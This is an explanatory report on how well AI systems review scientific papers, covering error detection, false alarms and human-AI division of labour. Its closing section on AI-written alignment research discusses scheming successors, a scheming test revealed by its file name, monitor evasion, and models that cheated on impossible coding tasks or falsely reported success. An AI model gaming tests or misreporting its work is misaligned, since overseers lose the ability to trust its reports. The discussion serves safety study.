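The later stages sometimes lost information. The significance stage found 53% of the significance flaws, but the finished review included only 45%. Fang and colleagues saw the same problem in ProReviewer, which logged some errors but left them out of its review.

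Two people examined a sample of 35 planted flaws and agreed that 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to raise. They accepted five of the six story flaws, but only three of the seven presentation flaws and three of the seven significance flaws. The system's lower rates for those two kinds may therefore be partly due to planted flaws that were too minor to raise.

A 67% detection rate leaves a good deal of doubt about a paper that passes. If 30 of 100 papers had a story flaw, the system would find about 20 and miss about 10. Even if it never flagged a sound paper, about 10 of the 80 papers it passed, or one in eight, would have a story flaw.

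### Why the detection rates differ

The choice of model matters most. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave three leading models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt that set out what to check.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
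|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Given the same short request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detailed 978-line prompt helped the weaker models most, but a prompt does not need to be that long. With a more concise version, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning.

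Instructions also affect whether a system uses its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the ability to run programs and download papers. In the astrophysics test, with the short request, it read the paper and replied without running any checks, finding 29% of the errors. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper.

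Skepthical has to download the sources a paper cites. On astrophysics papers, it caught 47% of the errors in how they described their sources, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had already covered more of that literature. In a small field, an AI reviewer is therefore likely to miss more false statements about earlier work unless it reads the sources.

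Results also depend on the kind of error. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of them. It caught 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to equations and numbers, its worst result. Alharbi's older models instead had the most trouble comparing distant parts of a paper.

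Real errors can be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes *SPOT*, a benchmark of 91 errors that authors had admitted in 83 published papers. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of them. It found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs in at least one of four attempts, but it found none of the duplicated images.

Newer models do better on at least part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the equation and proof errors in the mathematics and computer science papers. Those are the errors o3 was already best at, and the new test used a better method for recognising correct answers, so the gain is smaller than a comparison with 21.1% would suggest.

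Counting more of a model's guesses can double its detection rate. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted 713 errors that each undermined a key claim in a machine-learning paper. They asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage in its top three choices 19.2% of the time and in its top ten 39.1% of the time. A reviewer who wants the higher rate has to read ten suggestions instead of three.

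Dycke and Gurevych measured average changes in reviews, Fang and colleagues required the AI reviewer to list the flaw among the paper's weaknesses, and Xi and colleagues required it only to identify the right passage, so their figures can't be combined into a single ranking. It also isn't safe to compare them with the results at the *BMJ*, where human reviewers found about a third of major errors, because the papers and errors were different.

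### Omissions and overly broad claims

Even the best systems struggle to notice what a paper leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5 with reasoning set to high, found 71. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

In one case, Litvak removed the details of the study's preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out selective reporting. No system flagged the omission, which is particularly hard to spot because nothing in the remaining text is wrong.

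Claims that are slightly too broad can also get through. For *ScientistCrew* (2026), people checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers and found only one wrong. Most of the remaining errors were claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. One abstract said that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression.

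ScientistCrew's automatic auditor compares each sentence with a list of the study's claims. It approved a similar sentence about linear classifiers and linked it to the claim about logistic regression. A loose comparison would match the two because their meanings are close. The auditor needed to check how many kinds of linear classifier the team had tried.

AI reviewers sometimes catch contradictions like this in real papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports experts' comments on human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. In one case, only a reviewer running on GPT-5.2 noticed that an abstract claimed a device had "no passivation", meaning no protective surface layer, while a figure caption described a polymer coating.

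### False alarms and scores

An AI reviewer can catch more errors by making more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right. Some may have pointed to real problems in the original papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues did check for false comments, by running each system on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments were clearly false, though other AI models made most of these judgements. The rate depended strongly on the subject of the comment. Among the leading systems, 3% of general comments were false, compared with 30% of comments on the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers.

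Older models were much worse. Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported on SPOT matched a known error, or about 15 unmatched reports for every match. Son and colleagues counted every unlisted error as false, and their case studies suggested that few of these were real.

Users of OpenAIReview also complain about false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 283 comments that users marked as unhelpful on a public version of the tool. They judged 39% to be false alarms and another 17% trivial. About 22% were correct points that the author had dismissed, so an author's dismissal does not prove that a comment is wrong. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and 59% of the votes were positive.

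An AI reviewer's comments are more useful than its score. In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. His two models, which saw only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. The models in *PaperAnchor* (2026) lowered their scores only slightly when five numbers in a paper contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, though a review can quote a number without noticing that it is wrong. According to *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers' scores can also rise when only a paper's presentation changes.

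### How to use an AI reviewer

1. Find out which model the tool uses, and test it. Take a sound paper you know well, plant a few errors and see what the tool finds. Include at least one overstated claim and one deletion. This takes an hour or two and tells you more about your own field than a published average. Repeat it when the model changes.

2. Ask separate questions instead of requesting a review. For the story, give the model the four-step check of claims against results, and ask it to state exactly which people, methods or settings the study tested. Then ask about the design, the statistics and the calculations one at a time. The AAAI-26 tests support asking separately, though nobody has tested these particular instructions.

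3. Give the model the passages it needs to compare. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), people had found 13 contradictions in papers on microbes and cancer. Working from the full papers, the models found only one of them. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12. A reviewer will not know in advance where a contradiction is, but can always put the abstract next to the main results table.

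4. Ask what is missing. Name the things an honest paper in the field should report, such as all measures taken, excluded participants, failed runs and the preregistration, and ask where the paper reports each one. Litvak's results show why this is necessary, but not how well it works. The model can only establish that a statement is absent, so the next step is to ask the authors.

5. Make the model use its tools. Tell it to recalculate the important numbers with code and show the calculation. If a claim depends on a cited paper, supply that paper or check that the system actually opened it.

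6. Add a model from a different company. Pooling the results of six models raised detection from 71.6% to 83.3% in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. Litvak's general-purpose models found 91 errors together, compared with 71 for the best one. Running the same model again added nothing in Litvak's test. It did help o3 on SPOT, where the share of errors found rose from 18% in one attempt to 38% across four, but o3 was also much less reliable. Each extra model brings more false alarms to check.

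7. Read the notes as well as the finished review. If the tool works in stages, the notes may contain a serious problem that it dropped from the summary.

8. Check every criticism before passing it on. Ask for the exact passage behind each one and find it in the paper. Be especially careful with comments on mathematics, and with comments on figures if the model received only text.

9. Ignore the score, and don't treat a review without criticisms as evidence that the paper is sound.

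Before uploading an unpublished manuscript, a reviewer should also check that the journal allows it and that the provider will not keep the text. For AAAI-26, OpenAI agreed not to store the papers or reviews.

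## Decide when to rely on people, AI or both

AI reviewers already seem better than most human reviewers at checking statistics, reading code and finding contradictions within a paper. People are better at judging how much a problem matters in their own field. AI models tend to approve studies with weak designs, but experts often disagree with each other about whether a design is sound. A person and an AI system together should therefore catch more than either alone, especially if the person forms a view before reading the AI review.

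### Why the detection rates are not comparable

Reviewers for the *BMJ* found about 30% of the major errors in their test papers, and the AAAI-26 AI system found 64% of the flaws in its own test. The tests were too different for these rates to show that the AI system is twice as good. The *BMJ* reviewers read medical trials with nine major errors each, while the AAAI-26 system read computer science papers with one planted flaw at a time. The two teams also planted different kinds of error and set their own rules for what counted as finding one.

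A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same flawed papers, but nobody seems to have published one. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and tested whether AI models could detect them. People only confirmed that the flaws were real and important. They saw each flawed design beside the original and picked the sounder one, which is much easier than finding a flaw in a single paper that may not have one.

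### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports the best direct comparison, which used real papers without planted errors. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and weakest human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could search the web and open the authors' code and supplementary files.

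| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well-supported criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant, and the scientists agreed only moderately about which criticisms were important. Newer models may do better.

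These percentages describe the average criticism, not the whole review. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine. The limit probably encouraged the models to keep their strongest points. The best human reviewers received a total of 544 top-category ratings, and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author who got only the GPT-5.2 review would have had a higher share of useful comments but fewer than half as many.

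The scientists also commented on what the AI reviewers did well and badly. Of 132 favourable comments, 45 were about the reviewers' attention to statistics and methods, and 28 were about their inspection of code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its code and showed that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code, because it takes too long.

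The most common complaint, in 54 of 260 unfavourable comments, was that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. The criticism was factually correct, but the expert explained that teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep this material internal. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

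In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction over eight lines and gave an equation for it.

### What people at AAAI-26 thought

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members at AAAI-26 to rate individual reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people had not considered (0.61).

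AI reviews did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents thought these reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The first criticism matches the complaints about severity from the scientists who rated reviews of the 82 papers.

Among committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, while 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

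The survey was voluntary, so people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. The committee had more than 28,000 members but gave only 1,434 responses about AI reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may resent a person who has just recommended rejection more than an AI system that made no recommendation, which would explain why the AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members.

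Respondents' approval of AI reviews doesn't show that the reviews were accurate, either. Respondents could report when the AI found an error they had missed, or missed one they had found, but they could not report errors that everyone missed. A long, specific review can also seem more accurate than it is.

The blinded study *AI as a peer reviewer* compared 118 reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. AI reviews received a higher average quality score than human ones (13.2 against 11.4), but the score covered qualities such as focus, balance and politeness, not how many of a paper's errors the review found. The AI reviews always recommended major revision or rejection, so an editor could not have used their recommendations to identify papers that were nearly ready. The human reviewers recommended acceptance or minor revision in nine of 77 reviews.

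### Whether the research is sound

A reviewer can make accurate comments and still misjudge whether a study's design can answer its question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI models on this judgement, using 1,099 research proposals. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, left out the results, and labelled each one sound or weak based on the original reviewers' soundness scores.

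With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject a proposal unless its idea and design were clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. The false alarm rate rose from about 8% to 64%.

The harsh prompt made rejections less reliable. Of the 1,099 proposals, 458 were weak. At the average rates, a model with the ordinary prompt would reject about 119 weak proposals and 53 sound ones, so 69% of its rejections would be correct. With the harsh prompt, it would reject about 367 weak proposals and 409 sound ones, so only 47% would be correct. Approval with the ordinary prompt was little evidence that a proposal was sound, because about 37% of the approved proposals would be weak, compared with 42% of all proposals.

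Some models did much better than these averages. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 65% of the weak proposals and approved 75% of the sound ones. But a prompt that improves one model can make another useless. With the harsh prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 72% of the weak proposals and still approved 66% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything.

The labels are imperfect because the original reviewers had seen the results, so twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labelled weak. The models could recognise a gross flaw, though. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments clearly did not test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Ho and colleagues did not measure how well a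 second group of experts would have done, so the study doesn't show that people would have been better.

Models can also be too critical if a question invites criticism. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". The models reported errors in most of the articles, and one did so in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. In a manual check of some of these reports, some were wrong, some trivial and some plausible. A model may therefore give contradictory answers when asked whether a paper is sound and then whether it contains clear errors, and neither answer settles whether the paper is sound.

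### How closely AI judgements match experts'

AI models also tend to be generous towards research ideas. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The scientists rated hypotheses that AI models had proposed for puzzles in their own recent papers, judging how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was.

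Three models then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, but the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the human ones 4.36.

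These models were older, and they judged ideas rather than finished papers. The weakness may also be fixable. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it beat the leading AI judges by up to 27%.

Newer models come closer to experts on most questions. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) asked three experts to score 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least. The sample was small, and GPT-6 Astra had generated all the ideas it scored.

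Detail alone may raise a soundness score. Liu and colleagues had an AI system expand short summaries of ideas into full research plans without changing the core idea. For one of their two systems, the average soundness score from two AI judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the scores for contribution and importance did not rise. Some of the added detail may have made the reasoning more complete. But a paper can describe a weak design at length, so reviewers should be wary when an AI judges a detailed paper to be sound.

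Newer models have also improved at overall ratings, but similar gaps remain. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found that models anyone can download typically rated papers three to five points too high on a ten-point scale. The error was largest, at roughly 4.5 to 6 points, for the papers human reviewers rated lowest, so these models are a poor choice for screening out weak papers.

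*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested newer models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median score of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, as human reviewers did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8. The human scores separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the models' scores did. That comparison favours people, because the human scores had helped decide which papers got talks.

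Human decisions are also an uncertain standard. At NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, two committees independently reviewed about 10% of submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recounts that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model that disagrees with one set of reviewers may be wrong, or it may disagree about as much as another set of reviewers would.

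### What a second reviewer adds

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many errors both reviewers find. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the rates from the two tests above apply to the same papers, so a person finds 30% of the serious errors and an AI system finds 64%. If *b* is the share that both find, the share that both miss is 1 − 0.30 − 0.64 + *b*, or 0.06 + *b*.

- If their chances of finding each error are independent, *b* is 0.30 × 0.64, or 19%, and together they miss 25%.
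- If the AI system finds everything the person finds, *b* is 30%, and together they miss 36%, the same as the AI system alone.
- If they never find the same error, *b* is zero, and together they miss 6%.

The person is equally skilled in all three cases but reduces the share of missed errors by 11 percentage points in the first, 0 in the second and 30 in the third.

In the study of 82 papers, one AI reviewer made about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, close to the roughly 26% that another human reviewer made. Of the AI criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a group of people therefore brought in new and mostly accurate points.

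Adding more AI reviewers helps less because their criticisms overlap more. The researchers paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of that gap comes from review length, since one shared point is a larger percentage of the pairs when reviews are short. It is 4% of the 25 pairs between two five-point reviews, but about 1% of the 81 pairs between two nine-point reviews.

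Even so, three AI reviewers together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. A journal that replaced its human reviewers with those three systems would have lost the other 41%.

The test with planted errors in psychology papers also suggests that AI systems tend to miss the same things. Litvak lists 11 systems that individually found between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors, and all 11 missed the same seven deletions. If their misses had been independent and every error equally hard, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would be about one in 6,500, so together they would almost certainly have found all 100. A twelfth system would probably have struggled with the seven deletions too, but a person who knows what a psychology paper should report might have noticed what was missing.

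### Reviews are becoming more alike

Human reviewers may be less independent than they were. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured the overlap between two reviews of the same paper by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the shorter list. The average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. Each reviewer listed about as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.46 new ones on average, down from 6.12.

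AI use seems to be part of the reason. Gusev ran the reviews through an AI-text detector. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Similar wording explains only some of this difference. When a model rewrote older human reviews from outlines of their points, the measured overlap rose by just 0.9 points.

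But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed, or something else may have changed, so the comparison can't prove that AI caused the increase. Gusev also relied on AI models to extract and match the criticisms. More agreement can be a good sign if both reviewers noticed a serious flaw, but the editor still learns less about the rest of the paper from the second report.

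Editors can't assume that two reviews are independent just because the rules banned AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the ICML 2026 conference that randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy prohibiting language models and others to one allowing limited use. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. The two groups therefore differed less in AI use than their policies did, so the experiment may have understated the effects of using AI.

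### A division of labour

For most papers, the evidence supports using both, with different responsibilities:

| Judgement | Who should lead | How to use the other |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, statistics, code and contradictions | AI system | A person confirms each problem in the paper |
| Whether claims go beyond the results | Both, separately | Compare the two lists |
| What the paper leaves out | Person | The AI system looks for each item the person expects |
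| Whether the design can answer the question | Person | Treat an AI objection as a reason to look again and give little weight to AI approval |
| How serious a problem is in this field | Person | Ignore the AI system's ranking of problems |

The person should read the paper and write down its main problems before opening the AI review. Someone who reads the AI review first may check its points instead of looking for others, which brings the pair closer to the case where both miss 36%. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of this order. Fifty students will complete and lock their own reviews, then either receive AI feedback or keep working without it for the same length of time. The trial will measure whether the feedback helps them find more major problems without raising more false ones, but it has no results yet.

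AI can also comment on a finished review instead of the paper. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025, covering more than 22,000 reviews, in which reviewers who received such feedback revised their reviews 26.6% of the time. The feedback reportedly improved quality in 89% of cases and did not affect acceptance rates. Reviewers form their own views before they see the feedback, so it should do less to make reviews alike, though a model that gives everyone the same advice could still have that effect.

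An editor who can get one more report should usually ask a person with different expertise rather than run another AI reviewer. A second AI model is cheaper and may still be worthwhile for mathematics or code, where someone can verify what it finds. Reviewers should tell the editor which points first came from an AI system and which model they used. Otherwise, the editor may think two reports independently confirm a criticism when both reviewers got it from the same model.

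An AI reviewer can work alone when nobody will rely on its approval. For example, authors can use one to look for mistakes before submitting a paper, because a false alarm only takes them time to check. A person should work without AI when a journal forbids sharing the manuscript with an AI system, and should ask the editor for help with any code or statistics they cannot check.

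## Judge AI-produced research on AI safety

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check whether the systems do. AI systems now do part of this research. A company may use the results to decide whether to release its next model, so a hidden claim in a safety paper can do more harm than one in an ordinary machine-learning paper.

Safety claims are also harder to check. If a paper overstates how well a model solves equations, anyone can find out by testing the model on more equations. But if a paper concludes that a model would not take over its developer's computers given a real opportunity, nobody can safely create that opportunity to check. Researchers instead test something safer, such as whether the model lies in an invented scenario, and then have to judge what the result implies about real use.

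### How errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) help estimate the probability that their successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next system.

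Their first premise is that these estimates depend on judgements that people make badly. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear right answers, but on others people make systematic mistakes. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence, until later experiments and theories corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think that judging what a test implies about a more capable AI system is just as error-prone, but that developers might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

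Training for human approval mainly removes the mistakes people notice, which can make the remaining ones harder to find. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect on a small scale.

AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, the name reveals the purpose of the test. This mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer checking the statistics could overlook it. Later research might also rest on arguments that people cannot follow, and there could be so much of it that reviewers have to rush.

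The evidence for this argument is uneven. Current models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they acknowledge many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction that the errors will become harder to catch is plausible, but they do not test it.

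### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper it relies on is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. They give no numbers, so the figures here are made up.

Suppose a reviewer thinks, before reading the ten papers, that there is a 20% chance the system is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a result that is half as likely from a scheming system as from a safe one, so each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, together they divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds fall to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

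Now suppose all ten papers assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would be as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results, so the papers provide no evidence. The results are then 0.9 ÷ 1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, times as likely from a scheming system as from a safe one. Multiplying the original odds by 0.101 gives a probability of scheming of about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher than in the previous calculation.

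A reviewer who checked the ten papers one at a time could reasonably approve them all and still miss this problem. More papers of the same kind would barely help, since even 100 would leave the probability of scheming at about 2.4%. Testing the theory would help much more. If the team reduced its doubt about the theory from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.27%.

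Papers can share weaknesses because the agents that wrote them run on the same model, the people who reviewed them have the same biases, or the experiments use the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, but others may go unnoticed until a new system can do something that all the papers had ruled out.

A developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers instead of combining so many, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can only include links that someone has noticed.

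### Whether readers can allow for this

One reply is that readers already know AI-written research is unreliable and will give it less weight. If so, the main harm is wasted effort. A developer might learn only as much from a million AI-written papers as from a few thousand human ones, but it would not become overconfident.

This is partly right, but how the reader discounts the papers matters. Suppose a sceptical reader divides the odds of scheming by 1.2 for each of the ten papers, instead of by 2. The probability of scheming falls from 20% to 3.9%, which is more cautious than the correct 2.5%. But after 100 such papers, the reader would put it at about one in 330 million, when the correct answer is still about 2.4%. Given enough papers, a reader who discounts each one separately can still become overconfident. It is safer to set aside some probability that all the papers are wrong for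 the same reason.

Another reply is that researchers can check much of this work by experiment or proof. Joe Carlsmith made this case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* in April 2025, a year before Bowkis and colleagues published their argument. He points out that people are good at checking whether a score has improved, and have a good record of evaluating experiments and mathematics. Their record is much weaker in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He believes a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, and that AI systems could do a huge amount of it. Some of that work could improve the methods people use to evaluate the rest.

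For example, researchers could study whether a system that works honestly on tasks people can check also does so on tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure this directly without a way to judge the work on the harder tasks. As a partial solution, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. If a review method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers, it might also help experts with work that is beyond them.

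Bowkis and colleagues also discuss breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one narrow point. But some of these points may still be hard to judge, and existing methods do not cover how to combine answers that could all be wrong for the same reason.

### When researchers can measure the result

Research measured by a clear score supports Carlsmith's optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

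Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each method on the small model for about 30 minutes. Separate software scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could see one another's scores. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvement was specific to the tests the agents were trying to pass.

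For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when the agents worked towards only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

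The comparison with the researchers was uneven because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Each winning AI score was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The finding that the methods reduce bad behaviour has better support, because the agents never saw the hidden benchmark.

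The study also used safeguards that reviewers could request elsewhere. Much as in preregistration, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper before each test, and software locked the paper to prevent later changes. An AI overseer then compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that did not match their descriptions.

Even so, one claim needs a check that reviewers can make from the paper alone. The study's conclusion describes the methods as "preserving general capabilities". But scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not establish that capability is unchanged.

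Ten falls out of ten are also hard to dismiss as noise. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen about one time in 1,000. Some of the results came from the same model, so they are not fully independent. But even if those always moved together, all five models would show a fall only one time in 32. A more accurate conclusion would be that the methods avoided a large loss of capability but probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

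In a smaller test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This is closer to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit score, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training.

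### When experts have to judge

AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. One proposal was to measure whether an AI system gets better at evading a monitor when it can observe details such as the monitor's response time.

An AI system wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was confident in both scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

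The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree on 77%. None of the other 18 models scored significantly better than chance (50%).

Even the 60% may be partly luck. If 19 models had each tossed a coin for every pair, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have some real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time. Models released after it, such as Claude Opus 5, scored lower, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge.

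Some of the mistakes came from how the models read the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so a reviewer who asks an AI system to compare proposals should try both orders and discard any preference that changes. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test.

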